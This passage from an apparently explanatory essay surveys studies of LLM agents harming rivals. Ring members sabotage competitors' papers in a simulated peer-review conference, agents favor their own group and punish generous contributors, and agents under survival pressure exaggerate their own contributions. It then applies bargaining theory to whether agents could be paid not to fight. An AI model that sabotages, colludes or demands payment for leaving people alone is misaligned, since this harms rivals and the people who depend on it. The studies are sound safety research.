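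*When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of harm beyond an agent's assigned goal. In its simulated conference, 50 agents submitted papers and reviewed each other's, and two rings of five could give their own members top scores. A reviewer could also sabotage a competitor by scoring its paper two levels too low, with a 1 percent chance of an audit and a temporary ban. Ring members told to maximize the ring's acceptances had a good reason to sabotage competitors, because any of the five might take the place a rejected paper left open.

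The researchers then told ring members to count only their own papers. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, members still sabotaged competitors in 39 percent of their opportunities, compared with 12 percent for reviewers outside the rings. With Qwen3.7-Flash, the figures were 26 and 15 percent. A simple numerical agent with the same goal did not show this effect. Membership alone therefore made the models more hostile to outsiders. But they gave up almost nothing by sabotaging, so the experiment does not show that they would sacrifice much to harm a rival.

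In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), models dividing points between groups favored their own by a median of about 6 points, but by only about 2 when they could keep points for themselves. The favoritism vanished in all fifteen OpenAI models tested when a scripted history showed their group treating everyone equally.

Punishment is similarly unstable. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that models in a game of contributing to a common fund paid to punish the members who gave most. This punishment began in the first round, so it could not have been retaliation for earlier punishment. But the pattern reversed between models of different sizes and shifted with the wording of the prompt.

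*The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) found that models under competitive pressure exaggerated their own contributions and attacked their peers. Its prompts gave the agents a survival instinct, and an agent that knew it could not be eliminated might not feel that pressure. No agent in these studies was told that it was indestructible.

### Whether capable agents would trade their way out

Even an agent that enjoys harming its rival may accept payment not to fight. *Bargaining and War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2013) applies the Coase theorem to conflict. Under the theorem, rational agents will reach the outcome with the greatest total value if they have no private information, can bargain freely and can pay each other without limit. If they cannot pay each other freely, there may be no available deal that they all prefer to war.

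The agents can reach a deal when only one of them is spiteful. Suppose A cannot be hurt, values each unit B loses at 0.5, and would make B lose 10 by fighting. A would gain 5 from that damage, but would accept a share of about 63 instead of fighting for an expected 60. B would let A have up to 70 to avoid the fight. The deal needs enforcement, because A could take the larger share and attack anyway.

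When agreements can't be enforced, a payment has to leave the recipient with no reason to attack. In another of Jackson and Morelli's examples, a leader with a bias of 4 threatens an equally wealthy country. A payment of 8 prevents the war by giving the leader more to lose. A payment of 10 fails because it raises the leader's chance of winning from about one half to three quarters.

Trade can also work within a side whose members have different interests. Suppose both leaders in the first example receive 30 percent of the spoils and own 10 percent of the wealth at risk. Each leader expects to gain 3 from war, while the rest of the leader's country expects to lose 13. The rest could therefore pay the leader to keep the peace, if the leader's promise were binding. The owner of an AI agent might find it easier to change how it scores the agent, provided it still controls the agent.

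People who would lose 40 in a fight between agents could pay for peace too. If they promised each agent 10 for not fighting, the range in the earlier example would widen from 2 points to 22. But paying for peace rewards agents for being dangerous. Baliga and Sjöström describe a poor country, North, and a rich one, South, each dividing its resources between weapons and goods. If North has 10, South has 80, and war would cost North 5, North spends everything on weapons, while South spends 20 on weapons and pays North 15. They avoid war but spend a third of their combined resources on weapons.

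The payment depends on North's cost of war, not South's. If war cost North nothing, South would have to pay 20. Agents that lose little by fighting could likewise demand more in return for leaving people alone. People with nothing the agents want could not pay, and would depend on the agents' concern for them or on someone able to make the agents pay for the damage.
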